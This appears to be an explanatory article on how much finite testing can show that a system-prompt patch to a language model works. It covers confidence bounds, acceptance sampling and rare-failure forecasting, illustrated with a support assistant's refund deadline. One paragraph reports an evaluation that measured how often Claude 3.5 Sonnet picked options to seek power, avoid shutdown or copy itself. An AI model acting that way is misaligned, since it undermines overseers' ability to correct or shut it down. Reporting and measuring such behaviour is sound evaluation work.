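# How much finite testing can establish that a system-prompt fix to a language model works

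## The patch, the tests and the claim that it works

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. In a product such as a chat assistant or a customer-support window, the developer supplies a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the application places before every conversation. The model computes its reply from these instructions and the user's text together.

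According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, a documentation page for its Claude models, a system prompt supplies current information and "encourages certain behaviors", such as discussing topics factually. It makes some replies more likely and others less likely, but nothing in the mechanism forces the model to comply. A product may also have several system prompts in use at once. Anthropic publishes one version for its current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, but doesn't publish the versions it uses in other chats.

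Many of these instructions began as corrections. The programmer Simon Willison, who keeps a public record of Claude's prompts, wrote in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025) that one can often read a system prompt as a list of what the model did before somebody told it to stop. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), he compared two versions and found a long new section against reproducing lyrics and a line telling Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". OpenAI has used an instruction to keep a model from talking about goblins, and Anthropic has used one to limit the length of replies. A behavioural patch, or patch for short, is a change of this kind meant to stop or reduce one unwanted behaviour, called its target behaviour.

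Developers usually test a patch on some conversations before releasing it, but users then have far more conversations than anyone tested. Statisticians and reliability engineers have long studied how much tested cases show about untested ones, and their answer is fairly exact if certain premises hold.

### Why the fix goes into the prompt

Developers can also correct a model by training it further, which is slower than editing the system prompt. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it, and leaves the prompt unchanged. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates a model in ChatGPT. It fine-tunes the model on example answers, then applies reinforcement learning, in which it scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. It then runs a round of evaluations before launch.

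The same document describes an emergency in which OpenAI used both kinds of fix. On Friday 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model, and by Sunday it was clear that the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. A developer without a suitable older model would have to train a new one, which takes longer.

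In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2025) interviewed five practitioners who build products on language models. Most preferred editing prompts to fine-tuning because it was quicker and cheaper. One had considered a separate filter against attacks, but found that it would slow replies and wrote the guardrails into the system prompt instead. Teams that rent a model over the internet often can change little else.

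A prompt edit is also easy to undo. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character and prompts at Anthropic, gave an example in a November 2024 interview, printed in the Lex Friedman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. During training, Claude had developed a habit of opening its answers with "certainly". Askell wrote an instruction against it, but the model would switch to another affirmation, so the instruction came to list each word to avoid. Later training removed the habit, and Anthropic deleted the line. Askell called the system prompt "cheap to iterate on" and a "less robust but faster" way of solving problems.

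### Writing and testing a patch

Askell's recipe for writing system prompts starts from the tests. As Willison (2024) reproduced it, "You write down tests and find a system prompt that passes them." It has four steps:

1. Write a set of messages on which the model's default behaviour is not what you want.
2. Find a system prompt that makes those tests pass.
3. Look for messages to which the model now misapplies the new prompt, and fix the prompt.
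4. Expand the test set and repeat.

In step 3, the developer checks for overcorrection, because an instruction that fixes the original fault may also change the answers to questions that nobody had complained about.

Liang (2026) turns the same idea into a release procedure in *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems*. The team first writes tests that the current system fails, then changes the prompt or some other part, and releases the system only when it clears thresholds fixed beforehand. Every failure later found in production becomes a permanent test.

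Everyday practice is looser. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners about how they evaluate products built on language models. Twelve began with "vibe checks", trying things out and forming an impression. Thirteen used some kind of automated test. Eleven described trying to make their ad-hoc checks reusable, and most had not got as far as they wanted. A practitioner interviewed by Lee and Kahng described three developers spending an hour or two putting roughly 100 queries to the system: "if results looked good, we locked in the system prompt."

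In an invented example, a company's support assistant answers questions about bills. Customers have 30 days from purchase to ask for a refund, but in 2% of billing conversations the assistant gives some other deadline. A developer adds one system-prompt instruction that states the deadline and forbids giving any other. The team then runs a test suite, a finite set of 300 billing conversations, and records no failures. Reliability engineers would call this a clean run, and it is rather thorough by the standards of the interviews. The developer reports that the patch works.

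### What the numbers refer to

The 2% is the failure probability p, the chance that one conversation drawn from real use shows the target behaviour. It is a matter of chance both because nobody knows in advance which conversation will come next and because the model's reply to a given conversation is partly random. Askell pointed out in the interview that a prompt that worked once, two months ago, might turn out over 4 or 10 tries to work only half the time, both then and now.

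The assessor also has to define the unit of testing. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, notes that one exchange may be the natural unit for a narrow task, while settling a billing dispute can take several turns. The assessor has to say where a conversation ends and how to count one the customer abandons. In the example, the unit is one whole billing conversation, which counts as a failure if the assistant gives a wrong refund deadline anywhere in it.

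What occurs in real use, and how often, is the operational profile: the probability distribution of the conversations and conditions the product will meet. If P(x) is the share of conversations of kind x, and q(x) the chance of a failure in a conversation of that kind, then

p = Σ P(x) · q(x),

with the sum running over all kinds of conversation. Zhao gives the formula for conventional software, where a fixed input either fails or does not and q(x) is therefore 0 or 1. For a language model q(x) can lie anywhere between. The assistant's 2%, before the patch, might break down like this:

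| Kind of billing conversation | Share of use | Chance of a wrong deadline | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds never come up | 80% | 0% | 0.0% |
| The customer asks for the deadline outright | 15% | 4% | 0.6% |
| The deadline comes up midway through a dispute | 5% | 28% | 1.4% |

Suppose a second company runs the same assistant with the same prompt, but its customers quarrel more, and the shares are 50%, 25% and 25%. Its failure probability is 8%. So p depends on the customers as well as the assistant. In a real calculation of this type that Zhao cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on the assumed mix of the two.

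A grader, which can be a person, a rule or another model, must decide whether each test conversation is a failure. Reliability engineers call this grader the oracle. Zhao insists on distinguishing a failure from the grader's judgement of it, because a grader can miss failures or mark down acceptable answers. For example, a rule that searches replies for "30 days" would pass an answer that counts the 30 days from delivery, even though the company counts them from purchase.

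People easily confuse confidence with failure probability because both are given as percentages. Failure probability describes the assistant, while confidence describes the method the team uses to draw conclusions about the assistant from test results. Teams usually state the conclusion as an upper confidence bound, which is the highest failure probability that the tests do not rule out at a stated confidence level. If a team always computed its bounds this way at 95% confidence, and the assumptions behind the calculation held, the bound would be below the true failure probability in at most one test campaign out of twenty.

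Zhao's example, also about billing support, shows why the bound matters more than the estimate. In it, the service is acceptable only if the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5%. The tests give an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%. Although the estimate is below 2.5%, the evidence does not support accepting the service, because the results are still compatible with a true rate above 2.5%. The tests do not prove that the true rate is above 2.5% either.

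### Debug testing and acceptance testing

People test either to find and fix faults or to decide whether something is ready for use, and Zhao explains the difference by comparing testing to learning to drive. An instructor makes the pupil repeat difficult manoeuvres, because that is where faults show and practice helps. An examiner follows a set protocol, under conditions meant to resemble ordinary driving, to decide whether the pupil may drive alone. The number of errors in the hardest lesson would be a poor estimate of how many the pupil makes on an ordinary journey.

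Debug testing corresponds to the lessons. Testers look for failures to fix and deliberately pick hard or suspicious cases. In acceptance testing, they treat the system as if it were already in service and estimate how often it will fail there.

A simulation by Lee and Kahng shows how much the failure rate depends on how test inputs are chosen. They had a language model write test inputs for content-moderation prompts and checked the outcomes against fixed rules that stood in for a user's policy. Failures appeared in 3.1% of inputs when they asked for typical user inputs, and in 63.5% when their system looked for inputs likely to be hard under the current prompt. The hard inputs are more useful for repairing a prompt because they expose failures about twenty times as often. But the 63.5% figure is useless as an estimate of how often users will meet a failure, and even the 3.1% depends on how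 closely the model's inputs resemble what typical users write.

Finding and fixing many faults may not make a product much more reliable either. Zhao cites a 1984 study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Fixing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. In the support assistant, a developer could find dozens of odd phrasings that produce a wrong deadline, fix them all, and barely change p if customers hardly ever use them.

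Askell's recipe is good debug testing. It starts with messages on which the model fails and adds more of them. Such tests can still contribute to an estimate of p if the team knows how often each kind of case appears in the suite compared with actual use, and reweights the results accordingly. Zhao adds that reweighting cannot make up for kinds of conversation that the suite leaves out.

### Three things "it works" can mean

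The developer who reports that the refund patch works may have any of three claims in mind.

One claim is that the patch reduced the behaviour. Testing this requires measuring the old prompt as well as the new one. If the old prompt had a failure probability of 2%, it would have produced about six failures in 300 conversations drawn from real use, so a run of 300 such conversations without a failure suggests an improvement. Askell claims only a reduction when she describes her own patches. She explained that an instruction may say "never, ever" so that the model slips a couple of percent of the time instead of 20 or 30%. A reduction of that size is enough for a verbal tic.

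Another is that the behaviour is now rarer than a stated rate, for instance that fewer than 1% of billing conversations will contain a wrong deadline. This claim involves no comparison with the old prompt. It needs a maximum rate, a confidence level and a population of conversations, and Zhao's acceptance rule supplies all three. A patch can satisfy the first claim but not this one. Cutting the rate from 2% to 1.5% is a real reduction, but the rate is still above 1%, and a company with 100,000 billing conversations a month would still give 1,500 customers a wrong deadline.

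The strongest claim is that the behaviour is gone, meaning that p is zero. Liang notes that a test suite with no observed critical failures does not prove that the probability of one is zero. If the assistant still gave a wrong deadline once in a million conversations, a run of 300 would contain no wrong deadlines about 9,997 times in 10,000. Testing more conversations lowers the failure rates that could plausibly go undetected, but no finite sample lowers them to zero. Claiming that the behaviour is gone requires another kind of argument, such as showing that a program inserts the deadline into the reply from a database and the model cannot change it.

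For most companies the claim about a stated rate is the useful one, since it tells them how many wrong answers to expect.

### From "300 passed" to "failures are rare in use"

The developer relies on six premises to infer from a clean run of 300 conversations that the probability of failure in future ones is low.

1. **The tests are independent.** Whether the assistant passes one test conversation carries no information about whether it passes another, beyond what p already implies.
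2. **The grader is right.** Each of the 300 conversations that the grader passed really did contain no wrong deadline.
3. **Nobody tuned the patch on these tests.** The developer settled the wording of the instruction without seeing how versions of it fared on these 300 conversations.
4. **The test conversations follow the operational profile.** Outright questions, disputes and everything else turn up in the suite in the proportions in which customers bring them.
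5. **The model behaves in use as it does under test.** Given the same conversation, the chance of a wrong deadline is the same whether a tester or a customer is typing.
6. **The configuration stays the same.** The model, the system prompt and the rest of the service after release are the ones the team tested. Zhao counts the settings that control randomness, the documents the system retrieves, and the filters and routing around the model as part of the configuration.

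The simplest calculation treats each test as the toss of a biased coin. Zhao lists its assumptions as independence, an accurate grader, a matching profile and a fixed configuration. The premise about tuning matters especially for prompt patches because, under the test-first recipe, the developer edits the prompt until the tests pass. The premise about behaviour in use is included because the model's reply depends on its whole input, including any details that differ between a staged conversation and a real one.

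Running more tests does not make up for a false premise. If the six premises held, testing 3,000 conversations instead of 300 would tighten the bound. But if the grader overlooks answers that count from the delivery date, it will also overlook them in the larger sample. Zhao makes the same point about unrepresentative profiles and unjustified assumptions of independence.

Even a correct conclusion about p would not fully establish that the patch works, because the patch must also leave the rest of the assistant's behaviour no worse than before. Engineers call it a regression when a change makes acceptable behaviour worse. In conventional software a regression is often easy to recognise, as when a function that used to return the right value now returns a wrong one. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda from a software-engineering workshop, treats what counts as a regression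 as unsettled for systems built on language models, whose answers vary from run to run anyway, and leaves open which variation developers should accept. In the refund example, it would clearly be a regression if the patched assistant started quoting the 30-day limit to customers who asked how long their warranty lasts, but a grader that checks only the refund deadline would pass every one of those conversations.

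## What a run of tests without a failure shows

Suppose for now that all six premises hold. Each conversation then passes with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n.

If the probability of failure on each test is 5%, a run of 300 tests will have no failures about once in five million runs. If the probability is 0.1%, 74% of such runs will have no failures. A run without a failure is therefore strong evidence against a high failure probability but almost no evidence against a low one.

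### The rule of three

At 95% confidence, the upper bound is the failure probability at which a clean run would have a chance of exactly 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 300, this is 0.994%. If the true failure probability were higher, fewer than one in twenty runs of 300 tests would have no failures.

Taking logarithms turns the equation into n · ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the rule to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal. With ten tests the rule gives 30% and the exact bound is 26%, but by 300 tests the difference is negligible.

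So the developer can claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of billing conversations will contain a wrong refund deadline. For a company with 100,000 such conversations a month, there could still be up to about 1,000 wrong deadlines a month, compared with about 2,000 under the old prompt. The patch may have cut the number by far more than half, but 300 tests are too few to establish that.

Turning the formula round gives the number of clean tests a team needs before it can rule out a given failure probability:

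| Failure probability to rule out | Clean tests at 95% confidence | Clean tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires about 50% more tests, while ruling out a failure probability one-tenth as large requires ten times as many.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes the testing of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor when sensor readings call for it. The design allowed one failure in 1,000 demands, a fairly modest target because a simpler secondary system backed up the software. The utility owned a simulator that could produce demands in the proportions expected in service, and all parties accepted that they could judge each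 response correctly. The plan was to run 5,000 demands without a failure, slightly more than the 4,603 needed for 99% confidence that the software met the target. The regulator based its licensing decision on other, qualitative arguments.

### When a few tests fail

The same reasoning works if some tests fail. If k of n tests fail, the Clopper-Pearson bound (1934) is the failure probability p at which the binomial probability of k or fewer failures is 5%. For zero failures, this reduces to the formula above.

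In a run of 300, one failure raises the 95% bound from 0.99% to 1.57%, two raise it to 2.08% and three to 2.56%. With one failure, the bound is almost five times the observed rate of 0.33%, and the team would have needed 473 tests to get it back under 1%. In the reactor case, Littlewood and Wright calculate that a single failure raises the required number of demands from 4,603 to 6,636.

A team can also calculate a two-sided interval, which has both a lower and an upper limit. Kaur does this for a result in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, where 4 of 328 prompts drew a response that counted as more harmful than a standard refusal. The observed rate is 1.2%, and the exact 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. The model had answered each prompt five times, so the interval applies to the rate per prompt and doesn't give the rate per reply.

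### What 95% confidence does not mean

The calculation treats p as a fixed unknown number and only the test results as random, so the result doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that p is below 1%. To put a probability on p itself, the team must first specify a prior, which is how plausible it found each value of p before testing. Bayesian methods then combine the prior with the test results.

Littlewood and Wright use a uniform prior, under which every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start. After n tests with r failures, the updated distribution for p is a Beta distribution with density proportional to p^r · (1 − p)^(n−r). After a clean run, the probability that p lies below some value p₀ is

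1 − (1 − p₀)^(n+1).

This is the earlier formula with n + 1 in place of n, so the Bayesian requirement is one test smaller, at 4,602 demands for the reactor and 298 conversations for a 1% bound. With this prior, the tempting reading is numerically about right.

But the uniform prior doesn't fit what the refund team knew very well. It makes a failure probability above 50% as likely as one below, although even the unpatched assistant failed in only 2% of conversations. It also gives no weight to the possibility that the patch removed the behaviour completely. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that allow other priors, and the answer depends on the prior chosen.

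Littlewood and Wright have a further objection to confidence bounds, which applies even to the Bayesian version. Being 99% sure that p is below 0.001 is not the same as being able to act as if p were 0.001. They call that reading "dangerously misleading", because the remaining 1% of probability covers everything from 0.001 up to certain failure. They would rather ask how likely the system is to get through its next m uses without failing. With a uniform prior and n clean tests, the answer is

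(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 300 clean tests, there is a 50% chance that the next 300 conversations contain no wrong deadlines. At 100,000 conversations a month, those 300 take a little over two hours. The chance that a whole month contains no wrong deadlines is 0.3%, and the expected number per month is 331.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same pattern for software that runs continuously. An observer who starts with no knowledge of a program's reliability and watches it run for some number of hours without failing should give it even odds of running that long again without failing. A classical confidence bound can't be read directly as a forecast in this way, but Littlewood and Strigini note that the two approaches usually agree to within a factor of ten unless the observer has very strong prior beliefs.

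### Whether the patch deserves the credit

A clean run is evidence that the patch helped only if the old prompt would probably have failed at least one of the same tests. If the old prompt failed 2% of the time, the unpatched assistant would have had a 0.2% chance of passing all 300 tests, so the clean run is unlikely to be luck. At an old failure rate of 0.5%, the chance would have been 22%. At 0.2%, it would have been 55%, so even a patch with no effect would have passed more often than not.

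The second situation is common because a developer who patches the behaviour after a handful of complaints may not know whether the old failure rate was 2% or 0.2%. Running the old prompt through the same tests helps. If it fails 6 times in 300 and the new one never does, a standard test for comparing two proportions (Fisher's exact test) gives a two-sided p-value of 3%, meaning that a difference at least this unusual would arise 3% of the time if the prompts were equally good. With 5 failures against none, the p-value is 6%, just above the conventional limit of 5%. An old prompt with a true failure rate of 2% would fail 5 or fewer times in 300 nearly half the time, so the comparison could easily miss the 5% limit even if the patch is very good.

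Smaller improvements take many more tests to show. To detect a fall from 2% to 1%, a team needs about 2,300 tests of each version, assuming the usual standards of a two-sided significance test at the 5% level and 80% power (the chance of detecting the improvement if it is real). With 300 tests of each version, the expected counts are 6 and 3 failures, and chance alone commonly moves each count by about two. The power would then be about 17%, by the same approximation that gives 2,300.

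Comparing two versions takes more prompts than bounding one version's failure rate because both counts are uncertain, and because the team has to distinguish 1% from 2%, whereas with a clean run it only has to distinguish 1% from zero. Kaur calculates that detecting the next halving, from 1% to 0.5%, takes 4,670 prompts per version. Kaur also calculates the power of eight public test suites to detect that halving. AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, contain 520 and 400 prompts and have a power of 23% and 19%, respectively. The largest suite, with 2,100 questions, has a power of 59%.

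### Rates too low for a clean run to count

Bounding a single model's rate is easier, and Kaur finds that the same suites do rather well at it when the behaviour is common. Kaur uses the term false certification for a clean run by a model whose true rate is p, and calculates its probability as (1 − p)^n:

| True rate | 250 tests | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
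| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

These are the chances that a model with the stated failure rate passes. Calculating the chance that a model which has passed has that rate would again require a prior. Seven of the eight suites are large enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5% when the true failure rate is 1%, but none is large enough when it is 0.1%.

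Kaur then asks how far a clean run should move someone who is weighing two hypotheses, a higher rate p and a lower rate r · p. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the chance of the result under the higher rate divided by its chance under the lower:

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − r·p)]^n.

The new odds on the higher rate are the prior odds multiplied by Λ, so when Λ is near 1, the result barely changes the odds. Kaur mostly sets r to 0.5, because safety reports most often claim a reduction by half.

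In the refund example, 300 clean tests give Λ = 0.048 when comparing a failure rate of 2% with one of 1%. Someone who started with even odds should then think 1% about 21 times as likely as 2%. For 1% against 0.5%, the factor is only 4.5. For 0.2% against 0.1%, Λ is 0.74, so even odds on the higher rate fall only to about three to four. One failure in the 300 tests would still favour 1% over 2%, by a factor of about ten, because a 2% rate would produce six failures on average.

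For small p the formula simplifies, and the number of clean tests needed to reach a chosen ratio τ is about −ln τ / (p · (1 − r)). Read the other way, with the number of tests capped at N, it gives a rate below which no clean run can reach the chosen ratio:

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N · (1 − r)).

A run of 100,000 tests without a failure cannot halve the odds on a failure rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. With 300 tests, the limit is about 0.46%. Kaur concludes that for behaviours that occur at rates below the limit, developers should stop asking for bigger test suites and look for other kinds of evidence.

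How much evidence to require depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If releasing a bad model is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, Kaur's decision rule sets τ at 0.01. That requires 915 tests without a failure for a failure rate of 1%, and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%.

The arithmetic is sound, but Kaur overstates the result below the limit by calling it an "impossibility". The cap of 100,000 tests is a guess about budgets. The limit also depends on the alternative hypothesis. If the alternative to a rate p is that the behaviour has gone completely, r is zero and the limit falls by half. Kaur also assumes a fixed scoring rule and roughly independent tests, and correlation between tests would raise the limit. The harm rates are assumptions too, since few developers publish any.

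Kaur also shows that a more searching test can lower the limit. Suppose a skilled tester, free to adapt each message to the last reply, can provoke the fault in 90% of attempts if the model is bad and 10% if it is acceptable. One complete attempt that fails to provoke the fault then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. A fixed suite would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same at a rate of 0.1%. These percentages are illustrative, and the team would have to measure the 90% figure on a model known to have the fault, which it can do by restoring the old prompt. But the tester's conversations are not a sample of what customers write, so the result can't be used to estimate p.

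Engineers met the same limits in software for aircraft and reactors. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement that a flight-control system fail in no more than one in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once every ten billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with a single copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Littlewood and Strigini used their even-odds result to reach a similar conclusion. An observer with no prior beliefs who wants a median of a billion hours before the first failure must first watch the system run for a billion hours without one. Strong prior beliefs would shorten the wait, but then the confidence comes mostly from those beliefs. In one of their examples, an observer who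 tests for 1,000 hours and wants a median of a million hours must already believe, before testing, that the median is roughly a million.

Testing aircraft software takes so long partly because the tests run in real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from a million years to 1.3 years. The refund assistant is more like this system, since nobody has to wait for customers to arrive. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million at 95% confidence takes about three million conversations without a failure, which would cost $30,000 at an assumed one cent each.

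In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument after 20 years and denied having set any fixed numerical limit, although others had often quoted them as doing so. They had meant to show how much failure-free running each claim requires, and to let readers judge whether that much was feasible. Once cheaper computing makes very long tests practical, they wrote, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the oracle are completely trustworthy. A team that has run three million test conversations without a failure therefore has more reason to worry about its grader than about the rule of three.

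### Putting the tests where the failures are

In ordinary sampling, most tests use conversations that are unlikely to fail. Importance sampling tests more of the risky kinds, then adjusts the estimated failure rate to account for their overrepresentation.

Suppose the patched assistant gives a wrong deadline in 2% of the conversations where the deadline comes up midway through a dispute, and never anywhere else. Such disputes make up 5% of use, so p is 0.1%. In 3,000 ordinary tests, the team would see about 150 disputes and 3 failures. If it makes half the tests disputes, it would see about 1,500 disputes and 30 failures. Disputes are then ten times as common in the tests as in use, so the team counts each failure as a tenth of one, which gives 3 failures in 3,000 tests, or 0.1% again. The estimate is the same but rests on 30 failures instead of 3, and ordinary sampling would need about ten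 times as many tests to be as precise.

The team in this example knew where to look. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, have a procedure for finding out. The title refers to 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000. Measuring such a rate to within a standard error of a tenth of its value would take about ten million ordinary tests. Kim and colleagues worked with school mathematics problems written as templates, with slots for names, objects and numbers, and gave every filling of the slots the same probability. Their procedure has four steps:

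1. Draw problems from the ordinary distribution and record which ones the model gets wrong.
2. Raise the probability of the slot values that appear in the failures, draw again, and repeat for ten rounds.
3. Mix the resulting distribution with some of the ordinary one, so that no problem becomes so rare in the tests that a single failure on it would swamp the estimate.
4. Draw the final sample from the mixture, and multiply each failure by the problem's probability under the ordinary distribution divided by its probability under the mixture.

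A bad search in step 2 wastes tests, but the weighting in step 4 still makes the estimate correct on average.

The method reduces the number of test problems needed by more when the failures cluster more tightly. In one template for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 81% of failures occurred when a particular number was 35, and importance sampling reached a given precision with 156 times fewer problems than ordinary sampling. That was the largest gain by a wide margin. Most gains were above twofold, but many were below fivefold, and in a few cases there was no gain.

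The large gains also depended on majority voting, in which the model answers each problem several times and the most common answer counts. Voting removes occasional slips but not the errors a model makes consistently. The gain on that Gemini template was 156-fold with 16 votes, about threefold with 8, and almost gone with 4. A support assistant gives each customer only one reply, a setting in which Kim and colleagues expect their method to do less well. They tested only small models, and real conversations do not come as templates with known probabilities for every slot.

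A team that has seen no failures faces a more basic problem. The search uses failures to adjust the distribution it draws from, so if the first rounds contain none, the distribution doesn't change. When Kim and colleagues saw no failures in a million draws, they used the ordinary exact bound instead.

Concentrating the tests can even weaken the bound from a clean run. If the refund team devotes half of its 3,000 tests to disputes and nothing fails, only 1,500 tests cover the other 95% of use. Unless it assumes those conversations are safe, the team can rule out only overall failure rates above about 0.19%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 ordinary tests. Importance sampling can measure a small failure rate once somebody has found some failures. The team could start from the old prompt's failures, but doing so would reduce the number of tests needed only if the patched assistant still fails in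 the same kinds of conversation.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A single passing reply doesn't show whether the conversation had a one in ten chance of failing or one in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this chance for each prompt and call it the prompt's elicitation probability. They then use the highest values in a small test to predict the highest values among many more prompts.

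Their method goes as follows:

1. Draw m prompts from the same distribution as future use.
2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, either by sampling many replies and counting or by calculating the probability of a particular reply from the model's own output probabilities.
3. Convert each probability P into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln P), which rises as P rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, work out the share of test prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b.
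5. To forecast the riskiest of n future prompts, set the share to 1/n, read the score off the line and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima such as record floods. For a wide class of distributions, the far tail approaches one of three standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape. Under this assumption, −ln P for the riskiest prompt shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

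Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts fails once in 10,000 replies, and the riskiest of 1,000 fails once in 1,000. If P is the riskiest prompt's failure rate, −ln P falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. If the same factor applies to each further tenfold increase in prompts, −ln P is 3.9 for the riskiest of 100,000, which is a failure in about 2% of replies. A team that took one reply to each of the 1,000 prompts would very probably have seen no failures.

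Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they make a release look safer than it is. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

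In another experiment, they had a model write 100,000 system prompts giving an assistant various jobs and personalities. With these prompts, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They took samples in which no system prompt had made the bad option the more likely answer, and used them to forecast what share of all the system prompts would do so. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell-curve method.

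Unlike 3/n, this method can warn of failures that a clean run has missed, but its forecast has no confidence level and depends on ten data points and an assumed shape. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated beyond three orders of magnitude, and they held the distribution of prompts fixed. Calculating a reply's probability takes little compute, but it works only for a particular wording and requires access to the model's output probabilities. Sampling replies and counting the failures takes far more replies. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 for each prompt, and 500 where too few prompts had produced any failure. A refund assistant can give a wrong deadline in many wordings, so its developer would have to sample and count.

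Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, give a formal guarantee for a related quantity, the number of replies a model gives to a prompt before the first unsafe one. They borrow a method from medical statistics for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. If a prompt has produced nothing unsafe when its share of the testing budget runs out, they record only that the first unsafe reply would come later. They train a model on such data to predict a safe number of replies for each prompt, then use a second set of prompts to correct the predictions so that they hold for, say, 90% of new prompts, less an allowance for sampling error.

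The guarantee requires the prompts to be independent draws from the distribution that future prompts will follow, and the team must fix the number of replies for each prompt before seeing any replies. The replies to one prompt need not be independent of each other. The 90% is an average over all prompts. The other 10% may fail sooner than predicted, and the method doesn't identify them.

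## Pass marks, and retesting after a failure

The team needs a pass mark to decide whether an upper confidence bound is low enough to release a patch, and it has to choose the mark before it sees any results. Manufacturers face the same problem with goods they cannot inspect in full, and they handle it with acceptance sampling.

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of the Bell telephone system worked out the statistics. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), they looked for the cheapest way to inspect a product delivered in separate lots while still protecting the customer from bad lots. By the time they published *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941), ready-made plans had cut inspection costs for many Bell products. The US military then applied the method to bullets in the Second World War. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains that the military needed some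 testing to reduce the risk of malfunctions in battle, but would have had no bullets left to ship if it had tested them all.

### Plans and their two risks

A sampling plan consists of n, the number of tests, and c, the largest number of failures the team allows for a pass. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, the shortest plans that allow zero, one and two failures are (299, 0), (473, 1) and (628, 2). The first is the clean run from the rule of three. Under each plan, a patch with a true failure probability of 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

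The chance of passing at any other failure probability is

L(p) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k),

with k running from 0 to c. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tests fail. Engineers plot L(p) against p and call the result the operating characteristic curve. Some points on the three curves:

| True failure probability | 299 tests, no failures allowed | 473 tests, 1 allowed | 628 tests, 2 allowed |
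|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 86% | 98% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.03% |

Dodge and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories developed the ideas of consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a bad product, and producer's risk, the chance of rejecting a good one (Vandenbemden, *Brief History of ANSI/ASQ Z1.4*). All three plans have a consumer's risk of 5% for a patch that is right at the limit, but their producer's risks differ a lot. Suppose the refund patch has cut wrong deadlines to 0.1% of billing conversations, a tenth of the limit. It would still fail the 299-test plan 26% of the time, the 473-test plan about 8% of the time, and the 628-test plan about 3%.

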